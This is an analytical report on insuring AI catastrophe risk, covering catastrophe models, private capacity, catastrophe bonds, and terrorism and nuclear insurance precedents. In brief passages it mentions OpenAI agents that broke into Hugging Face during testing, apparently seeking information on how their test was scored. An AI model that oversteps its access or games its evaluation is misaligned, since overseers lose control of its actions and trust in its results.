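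Insurers object that the proposal would turn a risk that is easy to insure into one that is nearly impossible to insure. Without punitive damages, the near misses in the example would cost an insurer an average of $1 million a year, with a normal claim of $10 million. With punitive damages, the average would be about $9 billion a year, and a single award would be larger than any AI catastrophe that Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover. The size of the award would also depend on a court's view of a hypothetical disaster, which insurers could not predict from past claims. Weil also wants the law to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, but they would struggle to find an insurer willing to cover such awards.

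Insurers may not have to cover punitive damages, however. California and several other states already forbid insurance for them, because it would spare a company most of the punishment. Under such a rule, insurers could keep covering the $10 million of compensation while the provider paid the punitive damages from its own assets. The near miss would stay insurable, and the provider would still have a strong reason to avoid it.

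The objection still holds in part, because a provider that paid $90 billion would have about $10 billion left and, if it kept operating, would be far more judgment-proof than before. More frequent near misses would ease this problem, because the damages could be spread over more cases. With one near miss a year, each award would need to be only $9 billion.

The threat of such awards could also make near misses harder to study. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and insurers learned from it. A provider facing billions of dollars in damages would have a reason to hide any incident that the victim hadn't noticed, so a law like the one Weil proposes would probably need heavy penalties for concealment.

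## Estimates of the worst case and the capital to pay for it

A court that wanted to punish a near miss would have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers routinely make such estimates with catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate thousands of possible disasters and calculate the claims from each. Insurers and investors stake billions of dollars on the results for hurricanes. The best-known industry reports of 2026 on foundation models describe how a disaster might unfold but give little idea of its cost.

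### How a catastrophe model works

Suppose an insurer has sold cyber policies with $5 million limits to 2,000 companies, and 800 of them use the same model provider. (These numbers are invented too.) To estimate the claims from a 24-hour outage at the provider, a modeller needs four inputs:

1. Event frequency. The modeller gives the outage a 2% chance of happening each year.
2. Companies affected. Half of the 800 users have a backup that works, so the outage stops work at 400.
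3. Loss per company. Each of the 400 loses $20,000 an hour, or $480,000 in total.
4. Policy terms. The policies have a 10-hour waiting period, so the insurer pays for only 14 hours, or $280,000 per company.

The outage costs the 400 companies $192 million, of which the insurer pays $112 million. The modeller then repeats the calculation for other events. A real model has many thousands of them, but three are enough to show the method.

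| Event | Yearly chance | Companies that claim | Insured loss per company | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hour outage | 10% | 400 | $40,000 | $16 million |
| 24-hour outage | 2% | 400 | $280,000 | $112 million |
| Months of unnoticed wrong answers | 0.5% | 200 | $2 million | $400 million |

The insurer can use this list to find its probable maximum loss, which is its estimated loss in a severe scenario, at any probability it chooses. The 1-in-100-year figure is $112 million, because the chance of a worse year is below 1%. The 1-in-250-year figure is $400 million. Despite the name, the insurer could lose more than either figure. It would owe $4 billion if all 800 users of the provider claimed up to their limits.

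When modellers can't estimate how often an event will happen, they can still estimate its cost with a deterministic scenario, which assumes that the event occurs. The Geneva Association (2023) discusses both deterministic and probabilistic methods in a report on accumulated cyber losses, along with a kind of uncertainty that it calls irreducible.

### The missing inputs

Hurricane modellers can estimate how often storms occur from Atlantic records that go back to 1851. For AI, Allianz's *AI Risk* (July 2026) describes a small number of confirmed losses and a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part, though nobody can prove it. Even a perfect record of those incidents would mostly describe models that providers have since replaced.

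The number of companies affected is also hard to estimate. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the modelling firm CyberCube, says that an outside scan of a company's systems can show that it uses Claude, but not easily what for. It adds that questionnaires go out of date quickly, and that even well-meaning answers are likely to be wrong or incomplete. Reinsurers are further removed from the companies, since they insure whole portfolios. Joseph Harrison of the exposure management firm Allphins says in Intelligent Insurer's *Hidden accumulation is reshaping casualty and cyber underwriting* that matching policyholders' names may be enough for pricing single risks, but misses a lot in large scenarios, where losses spread through the links between companies.

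Cyber insurers at least know roughly what one incident costs. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of 69,683 cyber claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025. Half of the claims from large companies were above about $283,000, and the top 2.5% were above $22 million, nearly 80 times as much. With a spread that wide, a few dozen claims would give a poor estimate of the average, and AI insurers have no set of claims nearly as large as the study's.

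Policy terms are an uncertain input, even though insurers write the policies themselves. Most AI cover is silent, so an insurer may not know which of its policies would pay. Laux and colleagues drew a grid of six kinds of AI event against eleven types of policy, and left all 66 squares blank for each insurer to fill in. They argue, reasonably, that the right answers will differ between insurers, so a modeller can't take them from anyone else.

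These gaps multiply when an insurer estimates its total claims. In the example, 25% of the provider's 800 users claimed for wrong answers, at $2 million each. If the insurer knew only that the share was between 5% and 50%, and the average claim between $200,000 and $5 million, its total claims could be anything from $8 million to $2 billion, and it would still have to guess the yearly chance of such an event.

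An insurer in that position will probably charge for the uncertainty as well as for the risk. Rosanes reports a June 2026 warning that insurers without independent access to AI models could end up raising prices for everyone. A provider that let insurers test its models might therefore lower its customers' premiums, although insurers would learn much more from testing about how often a model gives wrong answers than about how many companies would claim for them.

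### Three reports, few numbers

CyberCube's report has the subtitle "A Framework for Quantifying AI-Driven Insurance Risk", but it contains no probabilities and no estimates of catastrophe losses. What it offers is a way to sort events into six families:

- legal trouble over a model's design or training data;
- wrong information given to a person, who then acts on it;
- wrong decisions that the AI carries out itself;
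- wrong decisions that cause physical damage or injury;
- attacks that use AI or exploit it;
- failures in the supply chain behind AI, including the foundation models.

Laux and colleagues consider the supply chain family among the most systemic, because it can affect all users of a model at once. The list helps identify losses that a cyber model would leave out, because cyber models mostly start from an attack or a breakdown, while an AI system can cause harm by giving a wrong answer when it is working as designed.

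Their example of a supply chain failure is Anthropic's withdrawal of its Fable 5 model in June 2026, three days after releasing it. The US government had pressed for the withdrawal because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic released the model again on July 1 with new safeguards. Few companies can have come to depend on it in three days, so the losses were probably small. But a government could order the withdrawal of a model that thousands of companies had used for a year, and records of past outages would not help a modeller estimate the chance of that.

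CyberCube sells catastrophe models to insurers, so it would benefit if they decided that AI needs a new model. According to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses*, CyberCube reported earlier in 2026 that insurers were treating AI as a "force multiplier" for ordinary cyber losses rather than as a separate class of risk. Under this approach, a modeller assumes that existing types of cyberattack become faster and more frequent. This may be adequate for attacks, but it would miss losses that don't involve one, such as those from an accounting app that gives wrong tax deadlines.

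Gallagher Re wrote its 2026 white paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells explicit protection against AI liabilities. In *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, Hill and Pocock argue that companies need such protection. Neither their summary nor Bolivar's article on the white paper, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, gives loss estimates. Bolivar reports the argument that AI failures are harder to model than natural catastrophes, which have clearer boundaries in place and time.

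That argument is only partly right. A faulty model version exposes a fairly well-defined group, the customers who used it between its release and its repair. The provider knows who they are and could in principle list them within hours. Insurers don't have access to that list, or a way to tell which customers relied on the wrong answers.

Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, also describes the danger without pricing it. *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026), from its research arm, the Swiss Re Institute, identifies growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a source of accumulation risk, but the summary has no scenario for a failure at one of them. Reinsurance News quotes the full study's warning that AI outages can spread through supply chains, and reports that loss data are still very limited and that forward-looking models may also perform poorly.

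A second Swiss Re study, published with the London School of Economics in September 2026, goes further and concludes that extreme cyber accumulation and similar systemic risks "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity", according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. The words "by definition" weaken the claim. If a loss counts as extreme only when it is too big for private insurers, the claim is true whatever the limit is, and insurers can't use it to work out whether the limit is $20 billion or $200 billion. Swiss Re wants governments and financial markets to share these losses, which would benefit it as a reinsurer.

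### The Lloyd's and Cambridge scenarios

Cyber insurers have had disaster scenarios with loss estimates for more than a decade. In 2015 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies imagined malware that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. They estimated the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. Insurers would pay $21 billion to $71 billion under many types of policy.

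In 2019 the same two organisations took part in a study of a hypothetical ransomware attack that spreads by email to more than 600,000 businesses within a day. The study estimated that the attack would cause total losses of $85 billion to $193 billion, of which insurers would pay $10 billion to $27 billion. In a 2023 scenario, a cyberattack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

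None of these scenarios is a forecast, and Lloyd's is a marketplace for cyber insurance, so it has an interest in making companies aware of the danger. But the scenarios specify what breaks and for how long, so a sceptic can dispute the assumptions, which isn't possible with a statement that a foundation model failure might be systemic. For example, an engineer might say that 50 generators is too many, and an insurer could rerun the estimate with 20.

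In the blackout and ransomware scenarios, insurers pay about 7% to 14% of the total loss, close to the 10% to 20% that Parametrix assumed for the CrowdStrike outage. The share for an AI failure might well differ, because liability policies usually have no waiting period and AI exclusions are becoming more common.

Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to build AI scenarios of the same kind, with an event definition, a probable maximum loss and an account of how losses spread. They suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of US output over five years if companies stopped adopting AI and insurers withdrew their cover. This estimate is based on earlier cyber scenarios and assumes that AI catastrophes would resemble them. It is better than nothing, but it doesn't measure what insurers would owe.

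### How much private insurers could pay

The following table compares some of these losses with the money available to pay for them. The AI insurance market is too new to have its own totals, so most of the figures are for cyber insurance or for reinsurance in general.

| Loss or source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Highest published limit on a single AI policy for deployers | $50 million |
| Insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage, highest estimate | $1.5 billion |
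| US cyber premiums in 2025 | $9.5 billion |
| Worldwide cyber premiums in a year | about $15 billion |
| Insured loss in the ransomware scenario | $10 billion to $27 billion |
| Insured loss in the blackout scenario | $21 billion to $71 billion |
| Reinsurers' capital for all risks, 2026 forecast | $705 billion |

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues judged that private cover has a rough ceiling of $50 billion, and that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would already strain private markets. They reached this judgment without a catastrophe model for AI. It carries some weight because the group includes staff of Aon, QBE and Moody's, who work with these markets every day, but several of them work for companies that sell or arrange cover.

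The ceiling initially looks too low, because a $50 billion loss is only 7% of reinsurers' capital. Hurricane Ian cost insurers more than that in 2022, and the reinsurance market kept working, though prices rose sharply.

However, the $705 billion also has to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else that reinsurers cover. They will put it at risk for AI only if premiums are high enough. In 2025 US cyber insurers spent 53 cents of each premium dollar on claims, and prices were still falling in early 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). If the ratio were the same worldwide, cyber insurers would have about $7 billion a year left after claims, before running costs. A $20 billion event would use up nearly three years of that.

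Suppose insurers wanted to cover a $50 billion AI event with a 1% chance each year. The expected loss would be $500 million a year. If the capital backed nothing else and investors required a 10% annual return, insurers would need about another $5 billion a year, and the total would be more than a third of the world's cyber premiums. If the same capital also backed nine unrelated catastrophes, as in the earlier reinsurer example, the total would be about $1 billion a year. The ceiling therefore depends on whether reinsurers believe AI losses are independent of the other catastrophes they cover, and it could rise a good deal if they were convinced of this.

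An AI catastrophe might not be independent of their investments, however. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies account for roughly three quarters of the S&P 500 share index's returns since ChatGPT launched. A hurricane in Florida rarely moves that index much, but a catastrophe that destroyed confidence in AI could reduce the value of insurers' own investments in the same month that the claims arrived. Even insurers with no AI customers would then lose money.

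Swiss Re Institute (2026), a study of the boom in capital spending, concludes that insurers are constrained mainly by insurability, not by a shortage of capital. The study covers assets such as data centres, which are easier to value than the harm from bad advice, but its conclusion also seems to hold for AI losses up to the tens of billions. Above that, capital becomes scarce as well. The Geneva Association cites a study which found that the cyber market would need five times its present capital to support even cautious forecasts of premium growth.

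Whether a ceiling refers to total damage or to insured claims also matters. If insurers paid a tenth of the total, as in the cyber scenarios, a $200 billion catastrophe would cost them only $20 billion. They would survive mainly because their customers paid the other $180 billion.

Policies that expressly cover AI are unlikely to reach the ceiling soon. A thousand policies with $25 million limits would all have to pay in full to produce $25 billion of claims. Silent cover is a bigger worry, because nobody has added up the limits of the older policies that might have to pay.

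### Borrowing capacity from investors

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer pass part of a disaster's cost to investors. For example, an insurer might use one to get $100 million of protection for three years against very large cyber events.

1. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to investors and puts the money in a trust.
2. Each year investors receive the interest on the money in the trust, plus perhaps 10% from the insurer.
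3. If a single event costs the insurer more than $500 million, the trust pays the excess, up to $100 million. A $550 million loss would cost investors half of their money.
4. If no such event happens, investors get their $100 million back after three years.

The insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay, because the money is already in the trust. This safety is expensive because the money in the trust backs only one risk, while a reinsurer can use the same capital to back ten unrelated risks.

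Beazley arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond, for $45 million, in January 2023. By the end of 2024, insurers and reinsurers had issued roughly $900 million in cyber catastrophe bonds, including bonds for Chubb, Swiss Re and Axis. That is small compared with the losses in the scenarios above, and Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market. The Geneva Association (2026) thinks raising much more will require more standardised policies, better models and an easier way for investors to sell their bonds.

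An AI bond would also need a trigger, the condition for paying the insurer, and each of the usual kinds poses problems.

The bond in the example pays according to the insurer's claims. For AI liability, those claims might arrive years after the bond was due to end, and investors would have to leave their money in the trust until the litigation was over. Investors and the insurer would also have to agree whether 500 wrong answers from one model count as a single event.

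Another kind of bond pays when the whole industry's losses pass a set level. An independent firm has to add up those losses, and it can't do this for AI until insurers record whether AI was involved.

A parametric bond pays when a measurement, such as an earthquake's magnitude, passes a set level. There is no accepted scale for how wrong a model is. Outages are easier to measure, and the reinsurer Hannover Re has sold a small bond, for about $14 million, with a parametric trigger for cloud outages. A bond for outages at a model provider could probably work similarly, but it would not cover losses from model errors, which insurers find hardest to detect.

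Investors also have reason to hesitate because an AI catastrophe might hurt their other investments. They like hurricane bonds partly because storms have little to do with the stock market. Investors would also know far less about the risk than the providers do, so Trout and colleagues doubt some researchers' proposal to estimate the chance of an AI disaster from bond prices, unless the models first undergo a costly assessment.

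### When the bond pays the wrong amount

Basis risk is the risk that a payment doesn't match the loss it was supposed to cover. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers that use one model provider. Each deployer loses $20,000 an hour in an outage, and the policies have an eight-hour waiting period. The insurer buys a bond that pays it $100 million if the provider is down for at least 12 hours in a row.

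| What happens | What the insurer owes | What the bond pays |
|---|---|---|
| An 11-hour outage; nobody has a working backup | $60 million | $0 |
| A 13-hour outage; 900 deployers switch to another provider | $10 million | $100 million |
| No outage, but 180 days of slightly wrong answers, as in the earlier example | $80 million | $0 |

The 11-hour outage ends one hour short of triggering the bond, so the insurer has to cover $60 million itself. The 13-hour outage triggers the bond, and investors lose $100 million even though the insurer lost little.

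A sliding scale would help. If the bond paid $20 million for every hour after the eighth, up to $100 million, it would pay $60 million for the 11-hour outage. It would still pay $100 million for the 13-hour outage, because the provider's downtime doesn't measure how many customers had backups. It would pay nothing for the wrong answers.

Even the length of an outage can be disputed. A provider's service may work for some regions or customers but not others, or respond so slowly that customers' software times out. The contract has to state whose measurements count, and using the provider's own status page would create a conflict of interest if the provider had bought the bond.

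### A flaw that reaches beyond the providers' customers

All of these estimates start from the customers of a particular provider, but AI can also lead to losses at companies that have never used it. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the software behind roughly 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws that let attackers take over web servers or read passwords from their memory. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) reports that attacks surged within hours and soon numbered in the millions. After the episode, the rating agencies AM Best and Moody's, as well as CyberCube, warned that AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws. According to AM Best, insurers have long been reluctant to take on much more cyber risk because they fear that one flaw could hit many policyholders.

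A broader example followed on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods used across the internet. Any company whose systems rely on those methods is exposed, whichever AI provider it uses. The two companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

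No insured loss is known to have followed. Still, the announcement shows a weakness in using past claims to estimate frequency. The flaws have always existed, so decades without a claim were never evidence that the cryptography was sound. But the chance that somebody would find them changed, and since two companies found them separately, others may too.

An insurer would have trouble even counting the policyholders at risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms. *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security rating firm Black Kite found support for post-quantum key exchange on at least one public system at about 21% of the 330,000 companies it monitors. This gives a rough idea of how many companies have started moving to post-quantum cryptography, but many of them probably got it automatically from their cloud provider,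 and one up-to-date website doesn't mean that a company's internal systems are safe.

PHP's users could close the two flaws by installing an update, at least where they knew they had PHP. Replacing cryptography usually takes years because it is built into everything from payment terminals to industrial equipment. The theft that leads to a loss could also predate the policy that pays for it. A thief who copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2022 might be able to read them in 2028, and the hospital could have bought cover from several insurers in between.

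An insurer could not find this kind of accumulation by mapping model providers or remove it with an AI exclusion. The hospital might not use AI at all, and the thief would need only the mathematics. Any claims would probably arrive under ordinary cyber policies as data thefts, with nothing in the file to connect them to a model.

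## Terrorism insurance after September 11

Before September 11, 2001, ordinary business policies in the United States generally covered terrorism because they didn't exclude it. This was silent coverage, like most AI coverage today. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Claims arrived under property, aviation, life and workers' compensation policies at the same time.

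Reinsurers paid about two thirds of the insured losses. Many of their contracts expired at the end of 2001, and reinsurers excluded terrorism from most of the new ones. Insurers didn't want to keep the whole risk, so they asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism too. ISO, which later wrote the AI exclusion forms, drafted the wording, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had approved it. Workers' compensation was an exception, because state law doesn't let insurers exclude terrorism from it.

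### Stalled building projects and grounded aircraft

Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of terrorism insurance "froze construction and grounded aviation". Both claims are too strong.

Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) also reports that the exclusions put construction projects on hold because lenders required the cover. Lenders and investors did react to the lack of cover, and in September 2002 the rating agency Moody's downgraded about $4.5 billion of bonds backed by mortgages on large buildings without it. But the best-known figure for stalled deals, more than $15 billion, came from a survey by the property industry, which was lobbying for federal help, and it referred to property transactions in general, not just construction. Private non-residential construction was worth well over $200 billion that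 year, so most building must have continued.

Construction spending fell in 2002, but the country had just been through a recession and the dot-com crash had emptied many offices, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the lack of terrorism cover. Share prices offer a partial check. Brown, Cummins and colleagues found in 2004 that shares in construction, property and transport companies mostly fell on news that made a federal insurance law more likely. If the lack of cover had been crippling those companies, their shares should have risen. They may have fallen because investors thought a formal program would make an unconditional bailout less likely after the next attack.

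The US government grounded aircraft on September 11 for security reasons, and flights resumed within days. Insurers then gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling liability cover for war and terrorism, and offered to replace it with only $50 million of cover. Many airlines could not have kept flying on those terms. Governments in the United States and Europe quickly provided cover, and flights continued.

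### How the federal program shares a loss

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most types of business policy, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. Insurers can set the price, and customers can refuse the cover. In return, the government pays part of the losses from a large attack, and insurers pay nothing for this in advance. The Federal Insurance Office describes the current rules:

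1. Certification. The Treasury secretary must certify an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the homeland security secretary. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States, and aim to coerce its people or government. The secretary can't certify an act that causes less than $5 million of losses.
2. Trigger. The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified acts reach $200 million in a calendar year.
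3. Deductible. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of policy the Act covers. This ranges from under $1 million for some small insurers to over $1 billion for the largest, according to Sartain (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.
4. Federal share. The government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible.
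5. Cap. Neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything for the part of a year's insured losses above $100 billion.
6. Recoupment. The Treasury later recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on business policies.

Suppose a certified attack in 2026 causes $10 billion of claims at three insurers. (The attack and insurers are invented.)

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C | Total |
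|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's premiums | $10 billion | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Deductible | $2 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Claims from the attack | $7 billion | $2.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Government pays | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | $0 | $5.6 billion |
| Insurer pays | $3 billion | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion |

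For an attack of this size, the federal money is in effect an expensive loan that policyholders repay through a surcharge. The Treasury must recover money when the insurers' own payments fall below a yearly benchmark, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. Here the insurers paid $4.4 billion, so the Treasury must recover the whole $5.6 billion plus 40%, or $7.84 billion. Everyone with a business policy of a covered type pays the surcharge, including customers who refused terrorism cover. They pay about $327 billion a year in premiums, so the surcharge would come to 2.4% of one year's premiums.

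Taxpayers are at risk only in much larger attacks. If insured losses reached $100 billion and insurers' share was $45 billion, the government would pay $55 billion. It would have to recover only 140% of the $13.7 billion between the insurers' share and the benchmark, and could choose whether to recover the other $41.3 billion. If insured losses reached $150 billion, the cap would leave $50 billion of claims unpaid.

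The Act doesn't cover AI accidents, but applying its formula to the worked example's portfolio of 1,000 deployers would cut the premium from $340,000 to about $124,000. The portfolio has a 1% yearly chance of a $2.5 billion shock, of which the insurer would pay about $520 million and the government the rest. A reinsurer could offer roughly the same premium by pooling the portfolio with nine unrelated catastrophes. The government can lower the premium without such pooling because it can borrow after the event instead of holding capital beforehand. An insurer that had ignored the shock and had only $166 million of premiums and capital would still fail.

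### The 2027 deadline

The program expires on December 31, 2027. The House passed an extension 373 to 15 in June 2026, and the Senate passed its own version unanimously in September, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. Both versions would extend the program to the end of 2034.

Newsroom America's *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban* (2026) lists the Senate's version of the extension for House consideration on Tuesday, December 8. If the House passes it unchanged, it goes to the president. The extension was therefore not yet law on December 5, but it looked likely.

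The Senate's version keeps the program's basic structure. The House's version would double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million, starting in 2029. It would also give the Treasury 30 days after an attack to announce that it is considering certification, and another 90 days to decide, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. If the House accepts the Senate's text, insurers will not get those deadlines.

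### Availability, price and take-up

The Federal Insurance Office finds that terrorism cover is generally available and affordable. It is available partly because the law requires insurers to offer it. From 2003 to 2025 insurers collected about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums, between 1% and 2% of all premiums for the types of policy in the program. That total is only slightly more than the insured loss from September 11, so customers have paid roughly what insurers would charge if they expected one such attack every two decades or so and had no other costs.

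About 27% of the broker Marsh's large clients had terrorism cover for their property in 2003, and around 60% did a few years later. Most business policies still include some terrorism cover, but take-up has declined somewhat recently. The Federal Insurance Office could not determine why from its data.

It is also hard to say how much of the recovery the program caused, because memories of the attacks were fading and reinsurers were rebuilding their capital. The office reports that "stakeholders" credit the program, but most of the 18 organisations that sent comments to the office represent insurers, brokers or large insurance customers, all of which benefit from the program. Older data are of limited help because state regulators did not generally require insurers to report on terrorism cover before 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

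Congress let the program lapse for 12 days in January 2015. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, claims that exclusions took effect automatically and made terrorism cover "effectively unavailable across commercial policies nationwide". This can't be true of workers' compensation, because effectively 100% of those policies cover terrorism, according to NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Some other policies did contain exclusions that depended on the program's survival, but the lapse was too short to show how a permanent end would affect prices or construction.

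The 2015 law gradually reduced the government's share of the risk by raising the trigger from $100 million to $200 million and cutting the federal share from 85% to 80%. Cover remained available, which suggests that private insurers could bear more risk than the original program required.

### Does free federal cover discourage precautions?

A government that covers part of a loss without charging for it may give insurers less reason to reward precautions. The surcharge after an attack does not depend on precautions either, so an owner who has spent heavily on guards pays the same rate as one who has done nothing.

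The effect is probably small for terrorism because the premiums are so low. Suppose the owner of an office tower pays $500,000 a year for insurance, of which 1.5%, or $7,500, is for terrorism. Barriers that halved the risk would save the owner at most $3,750 a year. Even if the premium doubled without federal help, the saving would be only $7,500 a year, which wouldn't pay for many barriers. Owners who install barriers mostly do so to protect people and reassure tenants.

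No Treasury secretary has ever certified an attack, so there is no direct evidence. The Federal Insurance Office found no sign that the program discourages insurers from selling cover, but that finding doesn't show whether their customers take fewer precautions.

Some loss of precaution might even be harmless. The economists Lakdawalla and Zanjani argued in 2005 that when one owner protects a building, terrorists may attack a less protected one instead, so some of the owner's spending moves the risk to a neighbour without reducing it. This argument wouldn't apply to a faulty model update, because an accounting firm that checks its model's answers doesn't make the fault more likely to harm other firms.

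### How an attack differs from a faulty model

The Act requires an intent to coerce, so an accidental model failure could not qualify, however large the loss. Some deliberate attacks might not qualify either. NotPetya damaged American companies, but its target was Ukraine. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem mainly to have been looking for information on how their test was scored. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in a comment to the Treasury that the terrorism program was not designed for cyber risk and that the government should set up a separate cyber reinsurance program.

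Deliberate attacks are in one way harder to insure than accidents such as software faults, because terrorists look for gaps in security and change their plans. But the government has secret intelligence about terrorists and can try to stop them, which gives it some reason to share the losses. For AI accidents, model providers have most of the useful information and can repair the fault.

An official would also find it harder to certify a model failure than a terrorist attack. A bombing has a date and a place, and investigators can usually list the damaged buildings within weeks. Even so, the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which President Obama called an act of terror. For AI, a program could define an event as all losses from one fault in one model version, from the version's release until the fault is repaired. This would work fairly well for an outage, but if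 a model gave slightly wrong answers for 180 days, officials would need the provider's records and would still have to decide which answers would have been wrong without the fault.

Even if an AI event were certified, the existing program would leave out many claims because it doesn't cover professional liability insurance. An accounting firm sued by a client over a model's bad tax advice would normally claim under that kind of policy. The program can include cyber policies, but many provide poor coverage for errors that involve no attack or breakdown.

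Insurers can control terrorism risk by limiting how much they insure around a likely target, but a fault in a shared model could harm companies wherever the model is used. If a faulty American model harmed companies in twenty countries, a program like this one would mainly cover the damage in the United States, and other governments would have to decide whether to help their own companies. The Federal Insurance Office's modelling already covers both kinds of risk. Two of its scenarios are set in Newark, New Jersey, and Ashburn, Virginia, while others start with an attack on an email provider or the mass cancellation of the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An insurer could use location to identify the policyholders exposed to the Newark scenario, but it would need a list of the email provider's customers to identify those exposed to that attack.

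Policyholders can reduce AI losses much more than terrorism losses. A shop owner can't stop a bomb next door, but a deployer can have staff check important answers, keep a backup model and limit what an agent may do without approval. In the earlier calculation, such checks cut claims in a shock year from 500 to 100. Leung and colleagues give shared models a clean score on moral hazard, which seems too generous because deployers affect how much damage a fault does. Free federal cover could therefore weaken prevention more for AI than for terrorism, unless the program required such checks or charged more to companies without them.

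### Could AI cover vanish as suddenly?

Trout and colleagues predict that a $100 billion AI catastrophe could cost trillions in lost output. Their prediction depends partly on insurers suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did after September 11, and making an economic slowdown worse.

Insurers could plausibly withdraw AI cover suddenly. In 2001 they still had to get their terrorism exclusions approved, whereas thousands of state filings for AI exclusions are already in force. Insurers could add these exclusions as policies come up for renewal, so most of the cover could be gone within a year.

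The prediction also makes a much less certain assumption, that companies would stop using AI if they couldn't insure it. Property lenders insisted on terrorism cover, but few companies need AI cover to borrow money or get permission to operate. Trout and colleagues themselves report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, when insurers had barely begun to sell cover for it. They also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. The survey is reasonable evidence that companies worry about errors, but not that insurance would reassure them. A company that had just watched a competitor lose $40 million to a faulty model might switch off its own model whatever its insurer did.

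An estimate in the trillions is harder to justify. Trout and colleagues cite forecasts that AI agents will produce hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year by 2030. At $500 billion a year, companies would have to abandon agents completely for five years to lose $2.5 trillion. A larger loss would need wider damage, such as a stock market crash or a long recession. That could happen, but it would mostly result from the catastrophe and the economy's dependence on AI. The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of insurance, which would require comparing the same catastrophe with and without a withdrawal of cover.

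September 11 is also a poor precedent for losses on that scale. Losing $3 trillion after $100 billion of damage is a ratio of 30 to 1, which would imply $4.5 trillion of lost output from the $150 billion that Trout and colleagues give for September 11 losses. The US economy grew in both 2001 and 2002, although terrorism cover was scarce for more than a year. Interest rate cuts and government support helped, and both might be available after an AI catastrophe too.

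At least 14 of the 37 named contributors work for companies that sell or arrange insurance. These companies would benefit if the warning persuaded customers to buy AI policies or governments to share the largest losses. The list also includes academics and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the report, contributors don't necessarily endorse all its claims, so the number of contributors adds little support to this estimate.

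The prediction also depends on insurers having a substantial amount of AI cover to withdraw. If they keep adding exclusions before any catastrophe, much of that cover will already be gone, and deployers will have to pay for most of the direct damage themselves.

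## Nuclear accident insurance as a template for AI

In the 1950s, American insurers offered at most $60 million of liability cover for a nuclear power plant, and electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Several proposals for AI copy the Act's method of making a whole industry pay for one member's accident, so that no single insurer has to bear the risk.

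### How the nuclear scheme spreads a loss

The original Act added $500 million of federal money to the insurers' $60 million and capped liability for an accident at the total. The industry has since taken over the government's share. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for July 2025:

1. Site insurance. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site.
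2. Payments from every reactor. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay up to 5% more if a court finds that this may not be enough.
3. Congress. If all that money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The table applies these rules to a loss the size of Three Mile Island's and to two invented accidents.

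| Who pays | $71 million loss | $6 billion loss | $30 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | $71 million | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners | $0 | $5.5 billion ($58 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) |
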